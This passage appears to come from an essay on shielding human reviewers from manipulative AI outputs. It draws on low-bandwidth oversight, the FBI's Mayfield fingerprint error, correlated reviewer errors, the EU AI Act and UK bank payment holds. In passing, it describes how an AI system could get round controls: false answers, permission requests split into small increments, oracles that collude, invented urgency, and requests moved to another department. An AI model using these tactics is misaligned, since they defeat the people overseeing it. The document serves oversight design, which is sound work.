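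A system with no motive to manipulate anyone could still pass on manipulative text. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* reports that the best suggestions for the second design had the oracle predict work that people would otherwise have done themselves. Dai proposed asking it for the best posts that would appear on an AI research forum. A reply to his entry in *Contest* raised the possibility that another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate their readers. A short list avoids this problem because 20 bits are too few to hold a post.

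### When one bit is the whole decision

The amount of information in an answer doesn't determine how much depends on it. If the form asked whether the company should grant access, a one-bit answer of "yes" would settle the matter. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an oracle that names the share likely to rise most. Investors might buy that share because of the answer, and so make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it.

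The payment form deals with this by asking the system for facts and basing the decision on the employees' reports. The system's false answer about late payments doesn't affect the decision, because the program uses the employee's figure of 60. This protection doesn't work for questions the records can't answer, so the company should not let an unchecked answer count in the system's favour.

A form also stops the system from choosing which true facts to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the framing of even accurate, verified evidence can steer a judge. With a form, whoever writes the questions does most of the framing. That person may be biased too, particularly if the company is keen to automate its payments, but colleagues can read ten questions and object to them.

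### Harmless pieces that add up

Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous when combined. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a company that trusts any message of up to 5 bits but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. The company asks one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half alone, the two oracles could each supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose verifying and rewarding each answer before asking for the next.

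A system could try to get full payment access by asking for permission to make payments under £500 in January, under £1,000 in February, and so on. Each request might be approved. The program should add up the permissions it has already granted and send the case to a senior manager once the total exceeds a limit. That manager sees more than the other employees, but a list of permissions is not very persuasive.

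The bits also add up across forms, so someone who read one complete form from the same system every week would take in over 1,000 bits in a year, ten times Christiano's upper figure. This matters only if the system can plan across forms, which is why Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that it should care about one question at a time. Follow-up questions carry a similar risk because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a model's answers can steer which questions come next. Fixing all ten questions in advance prevents this, but the reviewer then can't follow up on anything surprising in the answers.

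A group can also do harm without any attack. In Christiano's example, one member asks what the user wants, and another asks what action would best achieve it. Each question is harmless alone, but together they lead the group to single-mindedly pursue an imperfect description of the user's wishes. Christiano admits that being sensible won't prevent this, and that whoever splits the task must understand which combinations are dangerous.

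### Errors in the rule

Dividing a task into steps is much like writing a program, and mistakes are just as easy to make. Dai worried that nobody would be able to find them. If a group mistranslates a sentence after thousands of tiny steps, no member has seen enough to know which step went wrong. Saunders replied that designers could arrange the steps so that people could trace an error back from the wrong result. This seems optimistic for a long translation but reasonable for a form with ten questions. If employees choose from four answers to each question, a program can run the company's rule on all 1,048,576 possible sets of reports and list the ones that lead to approval.

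A rule that requires a request to pass all ten checks will reject some sound requests. If each check wrongly fails a sound request 5% of the time and the errors are independent, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of sound requests will pass. Allowing one failed check would raise this to 91%, but it would also let through requests whose flaws show up in only one check.

### What gets lost in the split

People have some knowledge that they can't apply when a task is split into small pieces. Christiano gives the example of translation, which he credits to Dai. If no translator may look at a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and a group that keeps splitting the text may end up looking up words in a dictionary. Saunders made the limit more precise. Under low-bandwidth oversight, a reviewer can receive only a fixed set of messages, so a table listing their response to each message could replace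 them. Anyone who doubts that a huge team of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

Christiano accepts that his scheme would lose some abilities. He replies that the group could still draw on outside experts if it learned when to trust them, but he concedes that this isolates the problem without removing it. A developer whose competitors use ordinary reviewers might not accept the loss. A company that uses the method for a few dangerous permissions a year has less to lose by being slow, but the form can still miss things. In the payment example, the program could only refuse, while a finance manager with all the facts might have suggested limiting access to £5,000.

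In the most detailed human experiment, Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument one step at a time. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, with supporting subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges who had not read the review then rated single steps, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step seemed sound.

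| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

In the last row, the group approved only 4% of the false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. The researchers also chose the cut-offs for a sound step after seeing the data. With other plausible cut-offs, the group approved 9 of the 25 false claims (36%). The small gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

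Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of those nine errors. In one case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which seemed to fit. Remarks scattered through the review made clear they were adults, but no short quotation could show this. A manipulative system could exploit this weakness by making claims that only the whole document would contradict.

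Ought's judges also saw far more than Christiano would allow. Most steps had up to 400 characters of quotations, or about 400 bits, so a stricter limit would probably have made the judges less accurate. Since nobody rated the complete arguments, the experiment can't show whether splitting them protected anyone from persuasion.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, and that nobody knows how far this holds for difficult research questions. Experts may still disagree about some pieces, such as how much weight an experiment deserves. The count of late payments is clearly easier to judge than the whole, but whether the company should trust the system with its money probably isn't.

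Splitting seems to work worst for detecting manipulation. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which handing out subtasks helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The pieces showed what a conversation was about but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. So if the system sends a memo as well as the form, a filter or a person with no power to approve the request should search the whole memo for signs of manipulation. The employees who check the answers need to know only whether that search found anything.

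## Fingerprint examiners: the order of evidence and the second reviewer

If each person sees only a small piece of a case, nobody judges the whole. Forensic laboratories need that overall judgement, so they try to protect it by controlling the order in which examiners see evidence and having a second examiner check the result. Both safeguards drew close attention after 2004, when the FBI wrongly matched an American lawyer's fingerprint to one found after a terrorist attack.

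### The Mayfield case

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a stolen van and sent the FBI images of fingerprints from the investigation. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's inspector general, describes what happened next.

Terry Green, a supervisor in the FBI's fingerprint unit, marked seven features on one of the prints from the bag and searched for similar prints in a system covering more than 47 million people. The computer returned 20 candidates from its criminal file. Green decided the fourth was a match and stopped comparing the others. That print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, whose prints were on file because of an arrest as a teenager.

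The FBI required a second examiner to verify every match. John Massey, a retired examiner with 35 years' experience, verified the match to Mayfield knowing that Green had already made it. Michael Wieners, a chief in the unit, reviewed their work and agreed. The FBI then watched Mayfield around the clock but found nothing that specifically linked him to the bombings.

On 13 April, the FBI learned that the Spanish police had compared the prints and got a negative result. Two days later, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in the match. Agents arrested Mayfield on 6 May. His lawyers chose an outside expert, Kenneth Moses, from three the FBI laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud. The court released Mayfield on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew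 its identification four days later.

### How four examiners came to agree

The two men's fingerprints were unusually similar. As many as ten features used to identify Mayfield also appeared in roughly the same arrangement on Daoud's finger. Daoud's prints weren't in the database that was searched. A computer search finds the closest prints in a database even when the right person's are missing, which makes such coincidences more likely.

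Green then began to see details of Mayfield's print in the print from Madrid. After looking at Mayfield's print, he changed five of the seven features he had originally marked, each time making the match look better. His original markings had been correct for four of those five. He ended up listing 15 matching features, five of which corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger. One part of the Madrid print did not fit Mayfield's print at all, which Green attributed to a separate touch.

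It is harder to say why the others repeated his mistake. Wieners told investigators that knowing Green's and Massey's conclusions had biased him, because he thought highly of both. He had not done a full examination of his own. Massey declined to be interviewed. He had kept no notes of his reasoning, and the FBI did not require any.

Some members of an international panel of fingerprint experts called the verification "tainted" by knowledge of Green's conclusion. The inspector general did not find enough evidence that this knowledge had swayed Massey, and noted that Moses had made the same mistake with no FBI colleagues to contradict. This is a good argument that pressure from colleagues was not the main cause. It does less to rule out the effect of expecting a match, because Moses also knew the FBI's answer. He later recalled that after he found eight shared features, his "mind shifted toward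 agreement with the Bureau's identification".

Someone who did not know Green's conclusion might have made the same mistake, because the prints were so alike. Still, the FBI's checks do not seem to have caught many mistakes. Wieners said that since becoming a unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although his unit had made thousands of identifications.

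### Linear sequential unmasking

Green's first impressions of the Madrid print were better than his later ones, which is a strong argument for recording first impressions and protecting them. Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for doing so. The psychologist Itiel Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, explains that examiners should start with the evidence itself and only then look at the suspect. For a fingerprint, it could work like this:

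1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene alone and records its features.
2. They see the suspect's print and compare the two.
3. They receive any other relevant information in an order that the laboratory has fixed in advance.
4. Whenever they change an earlier judgement, they log the change, the reason and what they had just seen.

The examiner can still change their mind, but a colleague can see when and why. With such a log, Green would have had to justify five changes that all favoured a match. The inspector general recommended recording features before the comparison and giving less weight to any that an examiner notices only afterwards. The recommendation let examiners look briefly at the candidates first and, if one looked promising, put it aside while they wrote up the original print. This saves work on searches that lead nowhere, but it means the examiner writes up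 the original after seeing the print that might bias them.

Choosing the order can be hard. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) describe an expanded version of the method, which starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant evidence. They asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, using a recording of the child's interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript, then watch the recording, and look at the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would start with the recording and then read the transcript. Some favored the recording as the original and most accurate evidence, while others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them.

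For the payment memo, the reviewer could start with the accounts, a record of the system's existing permissions and a one-line statement of the access requested. They would write down a provisional verdict, then read the system's factual claims, and then its explanation. If the company found in its logs that reviewers often switched from refusal to approval after reading explanations that contained no new facts, it would have good reason to suspect that the writing had swayed them.

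The comparison with fingerprints is imperfect. A fingerprint can be misleading, but nobody composed it to persuade an examiner, whereas the memo is both evidence and argument. If the company has no independent records to show first, showing the evidence in a different order will achieve much less. Logging makes persuasion easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

### What context does to a judgement

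When the FBI examiners first matched the print, they did not know that Mayfield was Muslim or had represented a convicted terrorist, but they knew both by the time the Spanish police disagreed. Wieners admitted that if the suspect had been more like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising, the laboratory might have re-examined the match more sceptically.

Experiments have found similar effects. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, describe a study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. This information may not explain all of the changes, because examiners sometimes change their judgements even when they learn nothing new.

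In another study they describe, researchers shuffled the computer's list of candidate prints before giving it to examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was.

In their own experiment, Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a criminal with three faces that a facial recognition program had supposedly found. Each face came with a confidence score of 98, 90 or 84, assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the face with the top score 4.21 for similarity and the face with the lowest score 3.20. But the scores did not affect whom they identified as the criminal, and the faces with the top, middle and lowest scores each received about a third of the choices. In a second task, participants most often picked whichever man the researchers had described as having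 committed similar crimes.

The participants were untrained, and most did badly on a check of whether they remembered the information they were given, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals. It does suggest that a confidence score can change how similar two faces look without changing the final decision.

If a confession influences the fingerprint report, the court counts it twice, because the court will hear about the confession anyway. This is a reason to hide such context from examiners, despite the usual objection that it is real evidence and can make their decisions more accurate.

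Suppose the odds that a suspect is guilty start at 1 to 10. A fingerprint match multiplies them by 10 and a confession multiplies them by 4, giving odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of guilt. If the confession has also made the fingerprint report four times as damning as it should be, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%, and the court would be much too confident even though nobody had lied.

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (Albright, Baltimore and colleagues, 2023) summarises a mathematical model by Bill Thompson that supports hiding irrelevant context from examiners. In the model, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly when such context makes examiners accept weaker evidence as a match. The model does not show how far examiners lower their standards in practice.

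The objection is stronger when one reviewer makes the final decision, since nobody else will combine the evidence. For example, whoever decides on the payment request needs to know about the system's past mistakes, but should learn about them only after checking the accounts. An employee who only counts late payments doesn't need that information.

### Cascades, snowballs and blind review

Dror distinguishes two ways bias spreads. In a bias cascade, the same biasing information reaches several people, as when police tell both the crime scene investigator and the pathologist that a death was murder. In a bias snowball, each person's biased conclusion also influences the next person. For example, information X biases Anna, then Ben receives X and Anna's conclusion, and Carl receives X and both their conclusions, so the case looks much stronger than it is by the time Carl agrees.

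The Mayfield case has elements of both a cascade and a snowball. The misleading similarity between the prints affected everyone who compared them, much as in a cascade. Later examiners also knew earlier conclusions, as in a snowball. Massey knew Green's, Wieners knew Green's and Massey's, and Moses knew the FBI's.

A blind second review hides the first reviewer's verdict and reasons. This stops the snowball, in which the first reviewer biases the second, but not the cascade, because both reviewers may still read the same persuasive memo. Dror quotes a 2024 Oregon court ruling that prosecutors could not tell jurors that another firearms examiner had verified a result, because the second examiner had known the original conclusion.

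A review isn't blind if the reviewer can infer the hidden verdict from being asked to review. The FBI asked for verification only after an examiner had declared a match, so verifiers could tell what the examiner had concluded. A company that sends only approved memos for second review would have the same problem. After the Mayfield case, an internal FBI team proposed that up to 10% of the bureau's blind verification packages should contain prints that did not match. But even at 10%, a verifier could still be 90% sure that a colleague had found a match.

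The team wanted only one blind verification per laboratory report. The inspector general objected that examiners would recognise it and take extra care with it, and recommended spreading decoys across all verifications and having someone other than the original examiner choose them.

A company also has to decide what happens when reviewers disagree. If a supervisor decides who was wrong, reviewers have a reason to avoid disagreeing. The inspector general suggested letting new examiners start again from the beginning. This is fairer, but it gives a bad memo supporting a payment request another chance of approval. Suppose two independent reviewers each approve 30% of bad memos. Both will approve 9%, and they will disagree about 42%. If each disagreement goes once to a new pair of equally good reviewers, the company will approve about 13% of bad memos. Treating disagreement as a refusal keeps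 the rate at 9%.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

The 9% figure applies only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. In practice, a memo that misleads one reviewer is more likely to mislead another.

Let p be the probability that a reviewer wrongly approves a bad memo, and let r be the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. When r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and when r is 1, they always make the same mistakes. For two yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability, the correlation is

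r = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where P is the probability that both reviewers wrongly approve. The numerator is the amount by which shared mistakes exceed what chance would produce. The denominator is the largest value this excess can take. Rearranging gives

P = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p at 0.3, the result depends heavily on r:

| Correlation (r) | Both wrongly approve | Share of the first reviewer's wrong approvals that the second catches |
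|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 13.2% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer lowers the false approval rate from 30% to 19.5%, half the reduction that an independent second reviewer would bring.

More reviewers may not help much either. In one simple model with a correlation of 0.5, all reviewers react identically to half of the bad memos and independently to the rest. Three reviewers would then all approve about 16% of bad memos, compared with 2.7% if they were fully independent, and a hundred reviewers would still all approve 15%. Agreement among four fingerprint examiners was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed.

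When the company requires both reviewers to approve, independent reviewers block more sound requests than correlated ones. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of sound requests, two independent reviewers will together block 19% of them, while two whose wrongful refusals have a correlation of 0.5 will block 14.5%. The extra refusals are probably worth accepting for something as dangerous as access to payments.

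### Making errors less alike

Having both reviewers read the same persuasive text raises r, even if they never speak to each other. A false figure in the memo will mislead both if neither checks it, and an emotional passage about small suppliers may sway both for the same reason. The company can reduce the overlap by varying what the reviewers read, what they know and which evidence they check.

For instance, one reviewer could read the memo while the other sees only a table of checked claims. A finance manager could work from the accounts and a security engineer from the system's activity logs, and they would notice different problems. The second reviewer could also begin with the case against approval, although the earlier experiment with arguments for both answers gives only modest support for this.

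The system under review should not write the different versions, just as it should not write the case against approval. The versions also won't help if both repeat the same unchecked figure.

A weaker second reviewer can be more useful than a stronger one if their errors are independent of the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer approves 30% of bad memos and an independent colleague approves 50%, both will approve 15%. If two reviewers each approve 30% but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will approve 19.5%. The correlated pair would be the better choice only if the independent colleague approved more than 65% of bad memos. A company could therefore reasonably choose someone from another department over a second member of the same team.

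Encouragingly, the Spanish police, working in a separate laboratory, reached a negative result even though they knew the FBI had named Mayfield. But their independence helped him little at first, because the FBI defended its identification before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed.

None of these studies measured r for people who review AI outputs, so 0.5 is only an illustration. A company could estimate r by planting bad memos and recording both reviewers' verdicts. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 60 of 200 planted memos. If their errors were independent, about 18 memos would get past both. If 39 get past both, r is 0.5.

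The planted memos would have to be convincing. Albright and colleagues describe how the Houston Forensic Science Center tests its examiners by slipping fake evidence into their normal work. Its director, Peter Stout, says that real evidence is often so poor that it is hard to imitate. Memos are easier to fake than that, but reviewers may still recognise the planted ones if they all share a style.

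### Leaving it to the other reviewer

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less when they think someone else will deal with a problem. A reviewer might skim a memo because a colleague will read it too, and the colleague might do the same.

This may have happened in the Mayfield case. At least two other FBI examiners looked informally at the prints soon after Green made the match. Both noticed differences as well as similarities, but neither finished the comparison. One thought it too difficult for the time he had. The other was concerned about several differences but recalled doing no more than mentioning his doubts in passing. Neither had formal responsibility for the result, and they may have assumed that the official verifier would catch any mistake. But they may simply have been busy, so the case is not good evidence of how often diffusion of responsibility happens.

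Even a modest loss of care could cancel most of the benefit of a second reviewer. If knowing about a colleague raises each reviewer's chance of approving a bad memo from 30% to 40%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 28% of bad memos will get past both. One careful reviewer working alone would have approved 30%.

The company could make each reviewer sign a separate verdict with reasons, and track how each one does on planted memos. It could also send only some memos for second review without telling the first reviewer which. This would give the first reviewer less reason to rely on a colleague, though the other memos would get only one check. A second review also exposes another person to the memo, so it makes sense to save it for the more dangerous requests.

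### Two people under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require a second person to check biometric identification, such as picking someone out by their face, which it treats as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) explains that Article 14 requires human oversight of all high-risk systems, including those used for hiring. Article 14(5) adds that nobody may act on a biometric match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

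The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone. EU or national law can also waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate. This is a large exception, because a wrong match in those fields can lead to detention, as it did for Mayfield.

The rule will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027. The Act originally set the date at 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed it. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

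"Separately" probably means that each person must do their own check, whatever they know about the other's. Green and Massey would probably have met that standard. One could argue that a check isn't separate if the person making it already knows a colleague's answer, but the article does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's verdict. The Act's recitals also say that the two people may belong to the same organisation, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that automatic logs of their separate checks could be enough.

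Even if the rule kept each person from seeing the other's answer, both would still be looking at a match proposed by the same system, perhaps with the same confidence score. An organisation could go further than the Act seems to require by hiding the score, mixing in faces the system did not select, and having each person record an answer before seeing the other's.

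## Delaying the action: held bank payments and cooling-off periods

A misleading memo that gets past two reviewers does no damage to the company's accounts until somebody grants the access. A holding period makes everyone wait between the decision and the action. Similarly, a change in the law has let British banks hold a payment since 30 October 2024 if they suspect that a fraudster tricked the customer into making it.

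That customer is much like a compromised reviewer. They have the authority to send the money and sincerely want to, but someone has misled them. Checking their identity doesn't help, because they are the account holder. Unlike the customer, a reviewer is paid to be sceptical, so they should be somewhat harder to fool.

### How a bank holds a payment

A British bank must normally get a payment to the recipient's account by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the banks, explains the exception in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank may hold a payment if it meets two conditions:

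1. It has reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer led to the payment.
2. It establishes those grounds by the end of the business day after it received the order.

The hold can then last until the end of the fourth business day after the order arrived. For an order received on a Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds and until the end of Friday to pay or refuse. The grounds must be based on facts rather than speculation, though the bank need not be certain. An unusual payment is a reason to look further but isn't sufficient grounds by itself.

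The bank may use the time only to contact the customer or others who might know more, such as the police or the recipient's bank. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what information it needs, unless it suspects that the customer is involved in the fraud or the law forbids it. The money stays in the customer's account, but they can't spend it. Once the bank establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must send it without waiting for the fourth day. It must also cover any interest and late-payment charges that the hold causes, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

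Some firms asked the FCA to confirm that banks could use a hold to talk the customer out of the payment. They pointed out that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. The FCA agreed that the law doesn't prevent banks from using a hold this way. The government had the same use in mind. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes a minister who hoped the extra time would "break the fraudster's spell".

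Firms also asked what to do if the four days ran out and they were still suspicious but had learned nothing more. The FCA replied only that the usual terms for refusing a payment still applied. A company designing its own holding period should decide in advance what to do in that situation.

### Thin evidence that holds work

Nobody seems to have published an evaluation of the power to hold payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026) covers two other measures against the same kind of fraud, mainly a rule that makes banks reimburse most victims. It found that losses fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. But the reimbursement rule took effect just over three weeks before the power to hold payments did, so the figures can't show how much holds contributed.

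One firm told Frontier Economics that it had started holding risky payments and that its losses were about 50% lower than its own forecast. It had also introduced new detection models, warnings and customer education, so the effect of the holds is hard to isolate. Comparing banks that hold many payments with banks that hold few would raise a similar problem, because the FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) makes clear that banks are free not to use the power to delay payments.

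The evidence is better for acting before the money leaves. Banks that had sent reimbursable payments to fraudsters recovered only 16% of the value. A company that gives a system access to its payments would probably also struggle to reverse the results.

Waiting alone looks much less promising. Victims of romance scams make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Frontier Economics cites data suggesting that victims of investment scams may take as long as 18 months on average to report them, though the data come from a firm that represents victims and may see unusually long cases. A four-day wait would have ended long before most of these people became suspicious. Many were presumably still in touch with the fraudster, so the figures don't show how long a deception lasts once contact stops. Banks told Frontier Economics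 that specialist staff often had to speak to customers directly to get them to reconsider.

### Cooling-off rights

In consumer law, the cooling-off period comes after the sale. In Britain and the European Union, people who buy something online or from a doorstep seller can usually cancel within 14 days without giving a reason. American federal rules allow three business days for many doorstep sales.

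Little good evidence shows that these rights improve buyers' decisions. On its own, a low cancellation rate could mean that buyers are happy with what they bought, that they have forgotten they could cancel, or that sellers are behaving better because buyers can cancel.

The cooling-off period for online purchases is easier to defend, because the goods arrive during it and the buyer can check them against the description. Someone who has signed up for a service on their doorstep may learn nothing new in three days. In both cases the sale stands unless the buyer cancels, and a buyer who is still persuaded has no reason to cancel.

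### Whether persuasion fades

A delay alone could still help if persuasion wore off quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, 2025) questioned people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o and found that 36% to 42% of the persuasive effect remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the study with debaters and canvassers, has a longer follow-up that surveyed 2,782 participants again after 5 to 10 months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on it.

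Neither follow-up covers the first few days, which is when a holding period would run. As a rough guide, suppose that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day and that 39% is left after 30 days. About 88% would then be left after four days. (The real decline can't be this regular, because almost nothing would be left after ten months, and Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14%.)

In the earlier example, reviewers approved 25% of flawed memos, and about 43% when persuasive writing added 7 points to every score. If they waited four days and scored the memos again from memory, the effect would shrink to about 6.2 points and they would approve 40%. After a month, they would approve 32%. Rereading the memos would probably undo some of this reduction, and reviewers who had already signed an approval might be reluctant to reverse it.

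Older research suggests that a wait could make things worse, because a message can gain force as people forget why they doubted its source. This is called the sleeper effect. Carl Hovland and his colleagues noticed something like it during the Second World War, when American soldiers watched an army film about the Battle of Britain. On some questions, the film had changed their opinions more after nine weeks than after five days. In 1951, Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people articles attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. The trusted sources were more persuasive at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later.

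Other psychologists had trouble reproducing an actual rise in persuasion over time, and by the 1970s some doubted that the effect existed. Later experiments produced it more reliably, but only when the arguments were convincing in themselves and people read them before learning that the source was doubtful.

A reviewer who reads the payment memo and then sees that a filter has flagged it is in roughly this position. Some weeks later, they may remember that three similar companies gave their systems full access but forget the flag. Persuasion declined in the recent AI experiments, but these didn't test the sleeper effect because the researchers gave participants no reason to distrust the source. Few holding periods would last for weeks anyway. An easy precaution is to show the warning before the memo, and again whenever somebody reopens the case.

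### Corrections work faster than time

New information can change a persuaded person's mind within minutes. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, a model that argued for a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it by 13.6 points out of 100. Participants then read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant in a later experiment was 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the second.

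All of this happened in one session, so the correction worked without a waiting period. The experiments had no group that waited without receiving a correction, and they don't show how long the correction's effect lasted.

Belief ended up below its starting point, which is slightly worrying because an AI that argues against approval might talk a reviewer out of approving a sound request. The final experiment is somewhat reassuring. For people who had first heard the case against a conspiracy theory, the second conversation left the effect of the first intact, so the correction didn't just reverse whatever people had heard before. However, the second AI could read the first one's instructions, including the instruction to mislead. A company checking a memo might have no such record of the system's goal.

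Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut its effect in favour of conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, partly because it didn't argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. When it did, it still had 64% of its effect without the instruction, and it relied largely on true statements that gave a false impression. Someone checking the payment memo during a hold should therefore look for omissions, such as the fourth company, as well as errors.

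### What has to happen during a wait

A holding period needs either new information from a source independent of the system or a new person to make the decision. Otherwise the same reviewer will probably make the same decision a few days later.

The costs point the same way. Let q be the share of approved requests that are bad, c the share of those that the hold catches, L the loss from granting a bad request, and D the cost of delaying a sound one. The hold is worth having if

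q·c·L > (1 − q)·D.

Suppose that 2% of approved requests are bad, that granting a bad one costs £200,000, and that delaying a sound one costs £500. The right-hand side, the average cost of delay, is then £490 per request. In the memo example, waiting four days cut wrong approvals from about 43% to 40%, so it caught about 5% of them. At that rate, the left-hand side, the average loss prevented, is £200 per request, so the hold costs more than it saves.

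If an employee checks the accounts during those four days and exposes half of the bad requests, the left-hand side rises to £2,000. If the company instead brings in a blind second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first reviewer's, that person will catch about 29% of the wrong approvals, and the figure is £1,150. (These sums leave out the sound requests that the extra check would wrongly stop.)

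### A holding period for the payment request

The company can borrow from both banks and consumer law, but it should change the default:

| | Held bank payment | Cooling-off right | Hold on payment access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Payments the bank suspects | Most online and doorstep sales | Every approved request |
| Length | Up to four business days | Usually 14 days in Britain | Two business days, or four if a check is unfinished |
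| If nobody confirms | The bank must still decide | The sale stands | The request lapses |

Banks handle far too many payments to hold them all, but a company grants this kind of access only a few times a year, so it can hold every approval rather than rely on a filter to spot the manipulative ones. The length of the hold should depend on how long the checks take. Two days is enough to look up late payments in the accounts and phone the finance director, and a longer hold with no further checks would add little.

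If unconfirmed requests lapse, a persuaded reviewer can't get one through by doing nothing. Some sound requests will also lapse because the person who has to confirm them is on holiday. The company should name a deputy for each person who confirms requests, and count these lapses.

Once the checks are complete, a manager who has not read the memo may end the hold early, much as a bank must release a payment it has cleared. Neither the reviewer who approved the request nor the AI system may shorten the hold. The reviewer may withdraw their approval at any time, since withdrawing it can't give the system access.

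The system should not contact the reviewer during the hold, even indirectly, such as through a paragraph about late payments in a weekly report that the reviewer reads. A company can control where its own system's messages go, whereas a bank can't stop a fraudster from phoning its customer. If somebody needs a fact from the system, a colleague of the reviewer should ask for it. If the system changes its request, the hold starts again.

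### Urgent requests, waivers and harm from reading

Some decisions can't wait two days. If a supplier will stop deliveries tonight unless it is paid, an employee can pay that invoice by hand without giving the system any access. The company should look for a small step like this before it allows an exception to the hold. Sometimes there isn't one, such as when the request is to shut down a server that is under attack. The hold could then do more damage than a wrong approval, so the company has to rely on whatever it can check in a few minutes.

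Urgency is also easy to invent, and a system trained on approvals could learn that memos with deadlines get waivers. The company should take deadlines from contracts and invoices, not from the memo. It should also record every waiver and later check whether the waived requests turned out worse than the rest. If they did, the waivers are exempting the requests the hold was meant to catch.

A system that can't get a hold waived may find a way around it. Losses from scams that used international payments, which the British reimbursement rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics thinks some fraudsters switched methods, though it couldn't measure how many. It also found signs that fraudsters were getting victims to make several small payments instead of one large one. A system could similarly take its request to another department, so the hold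 has to apply across the whole company. Adding up permissions, as the payment form's program does, would catch requests that the system split.

The company may not be able to rely on its bank to hold a payment either. Under the FCA guidance, all but the smallest businesses can agree with their bank that the rules on holding payments won't apply to them, and the company may already have signed such an agreement.

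A hold can delay only actions that the company controls, and it does not prevent harm from reading. It would not have helped the moderators who became ill, or changed Lemoine's mind about LaMDA. Correcting the claims in a memo may not be enough to restore a reviewer's wider beliefs. In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that people whom the AI had persuaded of one conspiracy theory also became more inclined to believe others it had never mentioned.

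## One review pipeline, worked through with numbers

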